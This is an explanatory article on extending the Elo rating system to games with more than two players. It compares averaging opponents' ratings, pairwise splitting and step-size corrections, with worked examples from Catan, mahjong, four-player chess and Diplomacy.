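# Rating systems for multiplayer zero-sum games: extending Elo beyond two players

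## The two-player Elo update and what more players change

The Elo rating system estimates players' strength from the results of their games. Each player has a rating, a single number that rises after good results and falls after bad ones. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess player, introduced the system for chess in 1959, and the World Chess Federation (FIDE) adopted it in 1970. Video-game leagues and football statisticians now use versions of it, and AI researchers use it to compare game-playing programs.

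Elo designed his system for games between two sides, but many popular games have more. Four people can play the board game Catan, a poker tournament may have hundreds of entrants, and in a battle royale video game up to a hundred players fight until one remains. Microsoft Research, which developed a rating system called TrueSkill for such games, describes Elo as unsuited to them. People extend Elo to them anyway, but the two-player formula can be extended in several ways, which produce different ratings from the same games.

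### The expected score and the update

Tennis and Formula One award points for results and add them up, so a player who enters more events collects more points, whoever the opposition was. An Elo rating is a different sort of number. Graepel and Herbrich (2006), in *Ranking and Matchmaking*, describe it as an estimate of skill whose purpose is to predict results. For a player with rating $R$ facing an opponent with rating $R_{\text{opp}}$, the prediction is the expected score:

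$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_{\text{opp}} - R)/400}}$$

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and $E$ is the average result the ratings predict. In a game without draws, $E$ is the chance of winning. Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, a lead of 200 gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91, or ten wins for every loss.

The formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so adding 1000 points to everybody's rating would leave every prediction unchanged. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) explains this for chess. The level of the scale is therefore a convention, and its middle is often set at 1500. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026), which rates AI agents at board games, also centres its scale at 1500.

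After the game, each rating moves in proportion to the gap between the actual score $S$ and the expected one:

$$R_{\text{new}} = R + K(S - E)$$

The constant $K$, called the K-factor, scales each rating change. Suppose $K = 32$ and a player rated 1500 meets one rated 1700. The underdog's expected score is 0.24 and the favourite's is 0.76. If the underdog wins, the underdog's rating rises by 32 × (1 − 0.24) = 24.3 points to 1524.3, and the favourite's falls to 1675.7. If the favourite wins, 7.7 points move from the underdog to the favourite. A draw moves 8.3 points to the underdog, who scored more than expected.

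*Achieving the Highest Possible Elo Rating* (2022) likens the Elo update to poker. Both players put rating points into a pot, the winner takes it, and a draw splits it evenly. In the paper's example, the favourite stakes 24.3 points and the underdog 7.7, making a pot of 32. The pot's size is $K$, so one game can't move a rating by more than $K$ points.

### The model behind the formula

The expected score looks less arbitrary once each player has a strength equal to $10^{R/400}$. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by the player's own strength gives

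$$E = \frac{10^{R/400}}{10^{R/400} + 10^{R_{\text{opp}}/400}}$$

So the chance of winning is the player's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. In the example the strengths are about 5,623 and 17,783, and 5,623 out of 23,406 is 0.24 again. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces it to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928.

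The model assumes that odds multiply. If A beats B three times for every loss, and B beats C twice for every loss, then A must beat C six times for every loss. Hamilton and colleagues derive Bradley–Terry from this requirement alone.

The update follows from the model too. Suppose the game has no draws. Before it starts, the model gives a win the probability $E$ and a loss the probability $1 - E$, so the logarithm of the probability of whatever then happens is

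$$\ell = S \ln E + (1 - S)\ln(1 - E)$$

A good correction to $R$ is one that makes $\ell$ larger, because the ratings would then have predicted the observed result with more confidence. To find the direction, one needs the slope of $\ell$ as $R$ changes. The slope of $E$ itself is $\alpha E(1 - E)$, where $\alpha = \ln(10)/400$, or about 0.0058. Putting that into the derivative of $\ell$, the factors of $E$ and $1 - E$ in the denominators cancel:

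$$\frac{d\ell}{dR} = \alpha\left[S(1 - E) - (1 - S)E\right] = \alpha(S - E)$$

This slope is the Elo correction, up to a constant factor. A step of size $\eta$ along it adds $\eta\alpha(S - E)$ to the rating, so $K = \eta\alpha$. The opponent's slope is the same with its sign reversed. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) derive the update this way in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*. Olesker-Taylor (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, describes it as stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step, which fits a model by small corrections, one observation at a time. In the worked example, the update raises the predicted probability of the upset from 0.24 to 0.29.

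Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, proves that the cancellation works only for the logistic curve, the S-shaped function used above. Elo's own book used the bell curve, for which $K(S - E)$ only approximates the gradient step, but the two curves are so close that chess players would hardly notice the difference. The derivation matters more for larger games because it shows how to build an update for them, by writing down a probability for the result of the whole game and adjusting the ratings along its gradient. One such probability comes from the Plackett–Luce model, which divides a player's strength by the sum of everyone's.

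A larger $K$ makes ratings adjust faster but also makes them noisier. By Szczecinski's approximations, a rating with $K = 32$ closes nearly two-thirds of the distance to its true value in about 22 games. Once it has converged, it fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 53 points. Doubling $K$ would cut the 22 games to about 11 but raise the standard deviation to about 75 points.

### Two meanings of zero-sum

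"Zero-sum" can describe games or rating points, and the two uses are easy to confuse. A game is zero-sum when whatever one player gains, the others lose. Chess scores of 1 and 0 add up to 1, so *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (2022) uses the stricter term "constant-sum", but subtracting half a point from each player's score makes the total 0.

Rating points are zero-sum when the changes after a game add up to zero. This always holds for two players with a common $K$, because their actual scores add up to 1 and so do their expected scores. If one player's $S - E$ is 0.76, the other's is −0.76.

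In a zero-sum game, the players' rating changes need not sum to zero, as chess under FIDE's rules shows. FIDE (2023) sets $K$ at 40 for a newcomer's first 30 games, 20 for most players rated below 2400, and 10 for anyone who has reached 2400. When a newcomer beats an established player with the same rating and a $K$ of 20, the newcomer gains 20 points and the opponent loses 10, which adds 10 points to the pool. Predictions depend only on rating differences, so a uniform drift in everyone's rating would not harm them. But newcomers usually enter at a fixed rating, and if the pool has drifted away from it, the first predictions for their games are wrong.

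A four-player game with one prize is still constant-sum, because the payoffs are 1, 0, 0 and 0 whoever wins. But one player's gain need not be a loss for every opponent, since two players who are behind can both improve their chances by holding back the leader.

### What the formula lacks with three or more players

With a third player, $R_{\text{opp}}$ no longer has a clear meaning. In *ELO System for Skat and Other Games of Chance*, Edelkamp (2021) considers several substitutes for it in Skat, a German card game for three. One can average the opponents into a single imaginary player, or update once for each opponent, which raises the question of which opponent to update against first.

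The expected score needs to change as well. On average, a rating moves by $K$ times the difference between the player's average actual score and $E$, so a correctly rated player's rating stays steady only if the two are equal. In chess between equals, both are 0.5. Four equal players each win one game in four, so if a win counts 1 and anything else 0, their average score is 0.25. If $E$ stays at 0.5 and $K = 32$, the winner gains 16 points and each of the three losers drops 16. Together the four players lose 32 points, so an average player keeps losing 8 points per game without playing any worse. Either the expected score between equals has to fall to $1/N$ for $N$ players or the actual scores have to rise.

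When players are equal, symmetry determines what $E$ should be. Errors in $E$ for unequal players also cause problems, even in chess. FIDE used to count any rating gap above 400 points as 400 for everyone, which limited the favourite's expected score to 0.92. ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* shows that a grandmaster with a $K$ of 10 therefore gained at least 0.8 points for every win, however weak the opponent. FIDE has since lifted the 400-point cap for players rated 2650 and above.

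A chess loser scores 0, but it is not obvious that second place among a hundred should score the same as last. *An Elo-based rating system for TopCoder SRM* (2019), which deals with programming contests, raises the question of what a player ranked $r$ among $n$ should earn if a chess win earns one point. For rating changes to sum to zero under a common $K$, the actual scores must have the same total as the expected scores. Dehpanah, Ghori and colleagues (2020), in *The Evaluation of Rating Systems in Online Free-for-All Games*, scale both totals to 1 for this reason. ("Free-for-all" usually means a game in which more than two players each play for themselves.) This constraint does not determine how to divide the total among the players.

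The right step size is also unclear. A larger game can carry more evidence than a two-player game. Microsoft Research measures this evidence in bits. If every order is equally likely, ranking $t$ players conveys $\log_2(t!)$ bits, which is 1 bit for two players, 4.6 for four and 15.3 for eight. This supports letting larger games move ratings further, but it does not settle whether the maximum rating change in a four-player game should be 32 points, 96 points (32 for each of three opponents), or something in between.

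### Winner-only results and finishing orders

The amount of evidence a game provides depends on how much of the result is recorded. A finishing order ranks every player, while a winner-only result identifies the winner but not the order of the losers. Among four equally skilled players, a winner-only result carries 2 bits of information, less than half as much as a finishing order.

Some games naturally produce a finishing order. Powell's *Generalizing the Elo rating system for multiplayer games and races* separates races, where the first to finish wins, from knock-out contests, where the last to fail wins. Both can rank the whole field. Poker tournaments and battle royales are knock-outs. The order is less clear in Catan, which ends when somebody reaches ten points. The other players can be sorted by their points at that moment, but a player on eight may have been a turn away from winning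 or stuck there for good, so treating that order as a true ranking adds information of doubtful quality. A finishing order can be reduced to a winner-only result, but it cannot be recovered from one.

Graepel and Herbrich favour finishing orders because almost any game yields one. They reject margins of victory because they think a player who is behind should be free to gamble on a comeback without fear of a heavier defeat. Finishing orders have a similar problem in games where only winning matters. If second place earns rating points in Catan, a player in second has a reason to guard it instead of taking a risk to win.

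### The even table and the lopsided table

Two small examples are enough to tell the extensions apart. Both have four players, and player A has a rating of 1500 in each.

| | Opponents' ratings | Opponents' average | A's two-player expected score against each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even table | 1500, 1500, 1500 | 1500 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
| Lopsided table | 2100, 1200, 1200 | 1500 | 0.03, 0.85, 0.85 |

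At the even table, nothing distinguishes the players, so each should win a quarter of the games. At the lopsided table, A is a clear favourite against two of the opponents, but to win the game A must also finish ahead of the player rated 2100, which should happen about three times in a hundred according to the two-player formula. A's chance of winning should therefore be far below a quarter, even though the opponents' average rating is 1500 at both tables.

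## Averaging the opponents' ratings

The simplest way to define $R_{\text{opp}}$ in a four-player game is to treat the three opponents as a single player with their average rating. Gautam Narula's rating system for Catan uses this method.

### One imaginary opponent

For each player, Narula averages the other players' ratings and puts the result into the two-player formula. This gives a pairwise expected score, $E_p$. To bring the value for equals down from 0.5 to $1/N$, he multiplies by $2/N$:

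$$E = \frac{2E_p}{N}$$

The winner's actual score $S$ is 1 and everyone else's is 0. Each rating then changes once, by $K(S - E)$, where $E$ is the player's expected score. With two players the multiplier is 1 and the formula is ordinary Elo. At the even four-player table, every player has an expected score of 0.25, so with $K = 32$ the winner gains 24 points and each loser drops 8.

The method requires no result beyond who won. That suited Narula, who had often seen Catan players jump from third or fourth place to win and so put little trust in the losers' finishing order.

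The multiplier has a weaker basis than the rest, because many other formulas also give $1/N$ when the players are equal. Narula kept this one because the rating changes looked sensible in a few hypothetical games. He then tried it on 80 real rated games, played by 28 people over 11 months. The twelve who had played at least six games had ratings from 859 to 1073, in an order that mostly matched his own impression of them.

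He didn't test whether the ratings predicted results. He thought a proper test would need at least 25 people with 25 games each, and only five of his players had played that many. The top-rated player won 40.9% of 44 games, while the formula gives about 33% against opponents at the pool's median rating of 980. That gap of about 8 percentage points could easily be chance, because the standard error on 44 games is about 7 points.

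### What the average hides

Because the opponents average 1500 at both tables, A's expected score at the lopsided table is also 0.25. A again gains 24 points for a win and loses 8 for a defeat.

But the player rated 2100 limits A to about three wins in a hundred games. At that rate A's rating falls by about 7 points per game on average, even if 1500 was accurate at the start. A gets 24 points for beating this table, the same as for beating three players rated 1500, though beating this table is much harder.

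Averaging fails because the expected score does not rise in a straight line with the rating difference. If it did, one opponent 600 points above A would exactly cancel two opponents 300 points below. On the Elo curve, A's expected score is 0.03 against the strong opponent and 0.85 against each weak one. These scores add up to 1.73, so A should finish ahead of 1.73 opponents on average, compared with 1.5 at the even table. A's typical finishing place is therefore better at the lopsided table, but A's chance of winning is far worse, and averaging the ratings misses both differences.

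### The ceiling on the expected score

$E_p$ can't exceed 1, so $E$ can't exceed $2/N$. In a four-player game the limit is 0.5, so a winner always gains at least $K/2$. Narula noticed that with $K = 32$, even a player rated a million points above everybody else would gain 16 points for a win. He didn't worry because he expected the problem only in unrealistic cases.

For Catan he was probably right, since even his top player won well under half of the games. In a game with less luck, the ceiling can keep a rating from ever settling. Someone who wins 60% of four-player games gains at least 3.2 points per game on average, however high their rating already is. The ceiling also falls as the number of players grows, to 0.25 with eight players and 0.02 with a hundred, so in a hundred-player battle royale the rating of anyone who wins more than 2% of games would keep rising indefinitely.

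### Do the points balance?

Narula liked the formula partly because he believed it to be "point neutral" among established players, apart from rounding. That requires the four expected scores to add up to 1, but at the lopsided table they don't:

| Player's rating | Opponents' average | $E_p$ | $E$ | Change for a win | Change for a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 (A) | 1500 | 0.500 | 0.250 | +24.0 | −8.0 |
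| 2100 | 1300 | 0.990 | 0.495 | +16.2 | −15.8 |
| 1200 | 1600 | 0.091 | 0.045 | +30.5 | −1.5 |
| 1200 | 1600 | 0.091 | 0.045 | +30.5 | −1.5 |

The expected scores total 0.836. Each game therefore adds 32 × (1 − 0.836), or about 5.2 points, to the pool, whoever wins.

The curve is again the cause. Each player's lead over the average opponent is $N/(N-1)$ times their lead over the table average, so the leads always add up to zero. Here they are 800, 0, −400 and −400. If the curve were a straight line, the expected scores would add up correctly. But the curve flattens at the top, so the 800-point lead raises $E_p$ by only 0.49, while each 400-point deficit lowers it by 0.41.

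A table with one weak player and several strong ones has the opposite effect. With ratings of 1500, 900, 1800 and 1800, each game removes 5.2 points from the pool. If the ratings are symmetric around their average, as with two players at 1700 and two at 1300, the expected scores sum to exactly 1.

Narula's claim was close to true for his own pool, where the rating gaps were small. A game between one player at 1073 and three at 859, the widest spread he recorded, would add less than half a point at $K = 32$. The claim would be far from true in a pool with gaps as large as the lopsided table's. Narula limits the harm from drift by starting newcomers at the median rating of established players.

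### Mahjong and a straight line

Tenhou, a Japanese mahjong site with several million registered users, also rates players against an average, but it uses a different expected score. 久米, 栗田 and 保木 (2019), in *エラーレートを用いた麻雀プレイヤの実力推定*, a report on estimating mahjong players' strength, give its formula for the four-player game:

$$\Delta R = c\left[r + \frac{\bar{R} - R}{40}\right]$$

Here $r$ is 30 for first place, 10 for second, −10 for third and −30 for fourth, and $\bar{R}$ is the average rating of all four players, including the one whose rating is changing. The factor $c$ starts at 1 and falls by 0.002 per game until it reaches 0.2 at 400 games.

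This is an Elo update with $r$ as the actual score, $(R - \bar{R})/40$ as the expected score and $c$ as the K-factor. The expected score is now linear in the ratings, so averaging the table's ratings loses no information that the formula could have used. Stephenson and Sonas (2020) implement the same rule in *PlayerRatings*, a package for the statistical language R, and use the same linear formula to predict results. The four expected scores sum to zero, as do the four results, so rating changes cancel exactly among players with the same $c$. They don't cancel between a newcomer and a veteran, because the newcomer's rating moves up to five times as fast.

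The linear formula fails when rating gaps are large, since a player rated more than 1200 points above the table average would lose points even for finishing first. Such gaps are rare in mahjong because luck keeps results close together. According to 久米 and colleagues, most players' average place is between 2.1 and 2.9, which corresponds to expected scores between +8 and −8 and ratings within 320 points of the table average. Tenhou's top room also admits only players rated 2000 or more, so a table as lopsided as A's is unlikely there.

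Under these conditions the average works quite well. 久米 and colleagues followed 13 players with over 500 games each. Two of them had almost the same average place, 2.49 and 2.50, but their average ratings were 1970 and 1553 because the first had faced much stronger opponents. They also had a mahjong program judge the players' decisions. The higher-rated player lost about half as much expected value per decision, which suggests that the rating gap reflected skill.

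The Danish mahjong association had a closely related formula in 2005, which Tina Christensen explained to Krismaratala in the newsgroup thread *Rating System* (Krismaratala, 2005). A player's expected game score was their rating minus the average rating at the table, and their rating changed by one-fortieth of the difference between their actual and expected scores. The formula also added 1 to each player's rating after every game. Christensen called this an unnecessary leftover, but with zero-sum scores it raised the total of all ratings by four points in each four-player game.

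### Four-player chess

Chess.com rates four-player chess with Glicko-2, a descendant of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. According to grable's *How the Rating System Works*, the site converts each result into wins and losses against a hypothetical player with the game's average rating. In games where only winning counts, the winner receives four wins and each of the other players receives 1.33 losses.

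This scoring avoids Narula's ceiling. Put an ordinary Elo update in place of Glicko-2, and let $p$ be a player's chance of winning the game. The rating is steady when the average gain equals the average loss:

$$p \cdot 4(1 - E_p) = (1 - p)\cdot\tfrac{4}{3}E_p \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{E_p}{1-E_p}$$

The odds of winning the game are one-third of the odds of beating the average player. With four equally rated players, each has a win probability $p$ of 0.25. $p$ approaches 1 as $E_p$ does, so a dominant player's rating can stabilize. At the lopsided table, however, player A's $p$ is still 0.25 because A's rating equals the average.

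The site originally averaged the ratings of each player's three opponents. In *Possible ratings correction to stop FFA teaming*, spacebar announced a switch to averaging all four players' ratings. If an 1800 player beat three 1200 players, the old rule measured the win against 1200 and each loss against 1400. The new rule uses 1350 for everyone. Spacebar argued that this balances the system because the four wins and four losses are now against the same rating.

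Plain Elo updates with $K = 32$ don't conserve the total rating. When the 1800-rated player wins, they gain about 9 points and the losers drop 38 in total, so 29 points disappear. When a 1200-rated player wins, about 25 points are added. The favourite wins far more often, so the total shrinks over time. The switch also reduces the favourite's predicted advantage. The 1800-rated player had to win 91% of games to keep a steady rating under the old rule, but needs only 82% under the new one.

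Players noticed that averaging hides differences between opponents' ratings. Indipendenza, in *How the rating system works*, complained that a player rated 2299 had beaten opponents rated 2400, 2491 and 2090 and gained only 18 points. The reply attributed the small gain to the winner's low rating deviation, Glicko-2's measure of uncertainty, which keeps rating changes small. That was probably most of the explanation. The Plackett–Luce model gives this player about a 16% chance of winning, compared with 22% against three opponents all rated 2327, the average. In an Elo update, correcting for this difference would have raised the gain by only about 7%. Averaging causes the largest errors when the ratings at the table differ by several hundred points.

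### A share of the total rating

Narula also considered dividing a player's rating by the sum of everyone's ratings. Four players rated 1000 would each have an expected score of 1000/4000, or 0.25, without any multiplier. He rejected the idea because the expected score changed too slowly. He estimated that five straight wins would raise it only from 25% to about 26%.

The more serious fault is that adding the same number to every rating changes the expected score. A player rated 2000 against three rated 1000 has an expected score of 2000/5000, or 40%. Add 1000 to every rating and it becomes 3000/9000, or 33%, although the rating differences haven't changed. Under the two-player Elo formula, a 1000-point lead means winning 99.7% of games against any one of these opponents, so neither figure is believable. The share is also an averaging method, since the sum of the ratings is $N$ times their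 average, and it too gives A 25% at the lopsided table.

Shares make sense when ratings measure relative strength, as the Ghost Ratings do for Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation. Diplomacy World's *How exactly does it work?* defines the rating as a win ratio, so a player at 120 is twice as likely to win as one at 60. Doubling every rating changes no prediction. Adding 1000 to each would make the predictions wrong, but nobody using the system has a reason to do that.

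On the site webDiplomacy, the step size for a standard game is the sum of the players' ratings divided by 17.5. Multiplying that by a player's share of the sum gives the player's own rating divided by 17.5, so a defeated player loses 5.7% of their rating whoever the opponents were. *Ghost Rating Formula* (TemplarsBane, 2023) describes the calculation as a pot. If one player is rated 100 and the other six total 950, the first stakes 5.7 points and the whole pot is 60. In a three-way draw, that player receives 20 points, for a net gain of 14.3. Stronger opponents make the pot larger, and the changes always sum to zero.

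Elo-like ratings need to be converted to strengths before they can be used to calculate each player's share. The Diplomatic Pouch, another Diplomacy site, converts a rating $R$ to a strength of $e^{R/500}$, then divides each strength by the sum of all the strengths. Adding 1000 to every rating multiplies every strength by about 7.4, so the shares stay the same.

The same conversion improves the averaged opponent. Yonni (2018) notes in *EIDRaS Ratings* that EIDRaS, another Diplomacy rating, uses an "exponential mean" instead of the ordinary one. This mean averages the players' strengths and converts the result back into a rating. On the Elo scale, A's opponents at the lopsided table then average 1911, because the player rated 2100 is so much stronger than the other two. With this average, Narula's formula gives A an expected score of 0.043, far closer to the true value than 0.25.

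However, each game now adds 14.3 points to the pool instead of 5.2. The ceiling still holds the 2100 player's expected score just below 0.5, and the other players' scores don't make up the difference, so the four sum to only 0.55. Yonni likewise reports that EIDRaS changes don't always sum to zero. Both faults disappear if one keeps the exponential mean of the opponents' ratings but divides the odds by $N - 1$, as chess.com's scoring does in effect, instead of multiplying the probability by $2/N$. The expected score is then exactly the Plackett–Luce probability of winning.

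## Splitting one game into pairwise matches

Averaging goes wrong because it merges the opponents into one player before applying the Elo curve. The alternative is to apply the curve to each opponent separately and add the results, which treats a multiplayer game as a set of two-player matches. *Rating system for asymmetric multiplayer games* (2015), written by the operator of a website for the board game Terra Mystica, calls this the "usual hack".

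For players $i$ and $j$, let $E_{ij}$ be the two-player expected score of $i$ against $j$. Let $S_{ij}$ be 1 if $i$ finished ahead of $j$, 0 if $i$ finished behind and 0.5 if they tied. Player $i$'s rating then changes by

$$\Delta R_i = K\sum_j (S_{ij} - E_{ij})$$

where the sum runs over the opponents against whom the system rates $i$. Every $E_{ij}$ here comes from the ratings held before the game, and all the changes apply together. Rating the pairs one after another would give somewhat different numbers.

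### Which pairs to rate

If an $N$-player game records only the winner, the only known pairwise results are the winner's, so the winner plays $N-1$ matches and each loser plays one. The RubyDoc.info documentation for *elo_rating*, a free software package, gives an example with $K = 24$ in which a player rated 1900 beats two players rated 2000. The winner takes 15.4 points from each and rises to 1931, and both losers drop to 1985.

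A finishing order settles all $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, which is six matches for four players and 190 for twenty. If the two losers in the example finish second and third, the winner still moves to 1931, but the match between the losers shifts another 12 points. Second place ends on 1997 and third on 1973. (The documentation prints the three new ratings in reverse order.)

Tom Kerrigan's "simple multiplayer Elo" matches only neighbours in the finishing order. Each player loses to the player one place above and beats the player one place below, so first and last play one match each and everyone else plays two. Weng and Lin (2011), in *A Bayesian Approximation Method for Online Ranking*, call this choice "partial-pair" and matching all pairs "full-pair".

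At the even table with $K = 32$, the three choices produce these changes:

| Pairs rated | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's pairs | +48 | −16 | −16 | −16 |
| All pairs | +48 | +16 | −16 | −48 |
| Neighbours only | +16 | 0 | 0 | −16 |

Because each match counts separately, a site can also leave some out. When rating an established player, the Terra Mystica site excludes matches against anyone with fewer than five games, since a newcomer's rating is a poor measure of how hard they are to beat.

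In a battle royale, a player who dies early may want a new rating before the match ends. LeFebvre, in *Designing a Leaderboard System*, rates each player as having lost to the lowest-rated player still alive and beaten the highest-rated player already out. At the even table, this gives the same changes as comparing each player with their neighbours in the finishing order. But one player's result against another is no longer always matched by the opposite result for the other player, so the points gained and lost need not balance. If the lopsided table finishes in the order 1500, 1200, 2100, 1200, the changes add about 10 points to the pool at $K = 32$.

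### One result counted several times

Narula considered rating all pairs before he settled on the average for Catan, and his example shows the main fault of rating all pairs, which is that one game moves the ratings too far. Four players rated 1000 finish a game, and with $K = 32$ their ratings become 1048, 1016, 984 and 952. The formula now gives the first player a 63.5% chance of beating the last, up from 50%. If those two had played only each other, their ratings would be 1016 and 984, and the chance would be 54.6%.

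The update treats first place in a four-player game as three separate wins. Three independent wins against equal opponents have a probability of 0.5³, or 12.5%, but each of four equal players finishes first 25% of the time. Last place is also twice as likely as three independent losses. Second and third place each have a probability of 25%, whereas exactly two wins and exactly one win in three independent matches each have a probability of 37.5%.

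Six independent matches, one for each pair of four players, have 64 possible sets of results. Only 24 of these correspond to a finishing order. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which no single game can produce. So the six pairwise results from a single game depend on one another.

Powell makes the same objection with a race in which A, B and C finish in that order. If A beat B and B beat C, then A must have beaten C, so adjusting the ratings for that third result uses the same evidence again. He also thinks it unfair to punish a competitor once per rival for a single bad race. He cites FiveThirtyEight's 2018 ranking of Formula One drivers, which splits each race into all its pairs. In a field of twenty, a driver whose engine fails on the first lap takes 19 defeats. If all twenty were equally rated and $K$ were 32, the driver would lose 304 points.

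For equal players, the number of opponents a player finishes above is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $N-1$, so its variance is $(N^2-1)/12$. If the $N-1$ matches were independent, the variance would be $(N-1)/4$. The over-counting factor is the ratio of the first variance to the second, $(N+1)/3$, which is 1 for two players, 1.67 for four and 7 for twenty.

The average rating change is still zero, because a player who gains too many points for good games also loses too many for bad ones. Narula acknowledged this defence. But the ratings become noisier. Szczecinski's approximation gives a standard deviation of about 53 points for two-player games at $K = 32$, and about 68 for four-player games between equal players.

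In very large games the update also overshoots. Suppose a hundred players of equal skill play a game and one is rated 10 points too high. That player's rating falls by an average of about 46 points, which leaves it about 36 points too low.

According to *Rating system for asymmetric multiplayer games*, many board-game sites use Elo with its standard constants, and a player who comes last among five can lose what feels like 20 games of progress. With five equally rated players and $K = 32$, the last-placed player loses 64 points. The operator found that this makes people cautious about whom they play, especially since they can lose a multiplayer game through no fault of their own.

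### Reducing the step

The simplest correction is to divide $K$ by $N-1$, so that each player's rating change is the average over their opponents instead of the sum. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel call this the "duelling heuristic" in *TrueSkill*, where they used it to run Elo on eight-player games of Halo 2 as a comparison for their own system. In Narula's example, the rating changes become +16, +5.3, −5.3 and −16. First and last place now change by as much as the winner and loser of a two-player game, and first place's expected score against last place after the game drops from 63.5% to 54.6%.

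The same rule fits an example in the documentation of the npm package *Teslo*. Players rated 1000, 900 and 800 finish in that order and move to 1010, 900 and 790. With an undivided $K$ of 32, they would have moved to 1019, 900 and 781.

Dehpanah and colleagues instead divide both the actual and the expected scores by the number of pairs:

$$S_i = \frac{N - \text{place}_i}{N(N-1)/2}, \qquad E_i = \frac{\sum_j E_{ij}}{N(N-1)/2}$$

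The actual scores and the expected scores now each sum to 1, so using them in $K(S_i - E_i)$ has the same effect as dividing $K$ by $N(N-1)/2$, a much larger cut than dividing by $N-1$. With $K = 32$ and four equal players, first place gains 8 points. With a hundred equal players, as many as in the battle royale games that Dehpanah and colleagues studied, it gains 0.32. The formula therefore needs a far larger $K$ than chess uses. The printed version also has $e$ where the usual Elo curve has 10, which reduces a 400-point favourite's expected score from 0.91 to 0.73.

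Lib.rs' *elo-multiplayer* (2022), another published package, uses these normalised scores but multiplies the change by $N-1$, which undoes part of the division. The step per pair becomes $2K/N$. The table compares what first place earns among equal players under each rule, with $K = 32$:

| Step per pair | 2 players | 4 players | 20 players | 100 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $K$ | 16 | 48 | 304 | 1584 |
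| $2K/N$ | 16 | 24 | 30.4 | 31.7 |
| $K/(N-1)$ | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| $2K/(N(N-1))$ | 16 | 8 | 1.6 | 0.32 |

All four rules reduce to ordinary Elo for two players, so we can't use that case to choose between them, but the variance calculation is more helpful. Over-counting inflates the variance by a factor of $(N+1)/3$, and dividing $K$ by that factor keeps the noise at the two-player level. With four players, first place would then gain 28.8 points, and a rating would move nearly two-thirds of the way to its true value in about 12 games, compared with 22 for two-player games.

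By this measure, dividing by $N-1$ is more cautious than necessary. In four-player games it takes the same 22 games as two-player Elo, and the standard deviation falls to about 39 points. That may suit a site whose players dislike volatile ratings, but it uses less of the information in each game than it could. These figures assume players of nearly equal skill. In uneven games, tuning the step on past results is safer than trusting any formula. *Generalization of the Elo system for interactions between many players* (Andrytsuliak and Martynyuk, December 2025) makes the step depend on the number of players and games, and uses gradient descent to search for the best settings.

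### Dropping pairs instead

In Powell's example with A, B and C, A's win over C follows from the other two results, so another possible remedy is not to rate it. Kerrigan's method applies this idea by rating only the $N-1$ matches between players who finished next to each other, which are enough to reconstruct the whole finishing order.

However, the finishing order then decides which matches count, and this biases the ratings. For the lopsided table, suppose that the ratings are correct and that finishing orders follow the Plackett–Luce model, which picks the winner with probability proportional to strength, then picks second place from the remaining players in the same way, and so on. If A finishes ahead of both players rated 1200, only one of those wins counts, because only one of those players finishes next to A. If A finishes between them, both the win and the loss count.

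The method therefore discards some of A's wins but keeps the losses that matter most. When A and a 1200 player finish next to each other, A is ahead 79% of the time, although A beats that player in 85% of all games. Starting from correct ratings with $K = 32$, A loses an average of 2.2 points per game and the 2100 player loses 0.5, while each 1200 player gains 1.3. The ratings move closer together and understate the real differences in skill.

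Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues, in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, prove the general result for ratings estimated from a whole record of rankings at once. Under the Plackett–Luce model, estimates from neighbouring pairs approach the true strengths only if all the players are equally strong. Estimates from all pairs, or from the winner's pairs alone, approach the true strengths whatever those strengths are.

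In simulations with up to 1,000 rankings, using all pairs gave about the same squared error as a standard maximum-likelihood algorithm, and using only pairs of neighbours gave a larger error. With ten items and 100 rankings, the estimates improved as the data included not just the winner's pairs but also those of the second-placed item, the third-placed item and so on. Using only the winner's pairs thus gives unbiased but less precise estimates.

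One can also choose pairs whose comparisons are independent, which holds under the Plackett–Luce model if no player appears in more than one pair and the pairing doesn't depend on the result. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) splits rankings this way because its proofs require independence. *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (2014) studies random pairs of this kind alongside the use of all pairs, which treats the comparisons as independent even though they aren't. Using only independent pairs in a four-player game means rating two matches and ignoring the other four. A rating system has little reason to discard those matches, since a smaller step deals with the over-counting and keeps the evidence.

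### Opponents beaten and games won

Pairwise splitting fixes one fault of averaging completely. Each pair is an ordinary two-player match whose expected scores add up to 1, so with a common $K$ no points enter or leave the pool, whatever the ratings are. At the lopsided table, where Narula's expected scores summed to 0.836, the pairwise ones sum to 1 after normalising:

| Player's rating | Sum of $E_{ij}$ | Divided by 6 | Plackett–Luce chance of winning |
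|---|---|---|---|
| 2100 | 2.958 | 0.493 | 0.959 |
| 1500 (A) | 1.729 | 0.288 | 0.030 |
| 1200 | 0.657 | 0.109 | 0.005 |
| 1200 | 0.657 | 0.109 | 0.005 |

A almost never wins, but A's normalised expected score is 0.288, higher than the 0.25 at the even table, because the score reflects how many opponents A should finish above. Under the Plackett–Luce model, A comes second in 71% of games.

*An Elo-based Rating System for Topcoder Single Round Matches* (Batty, 2019) turns the same sum into an expected rank, which is 1 plus the sum of each opponent's chance of finishing ahead. A's expected rank is 2.27, compared with 2.5 at the even table.

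Dehpanah and colleagues misleadingly call the normalised sum the overall probability of winning. Like Narula's formula, it cannot exceed $2/N$, so even a certain winner of a four-player game would get only 0.5. This limit causes no problem here because the actual score for first place is also $2/N$, so a player who always wins gains almost nothing once their rating is high enough.

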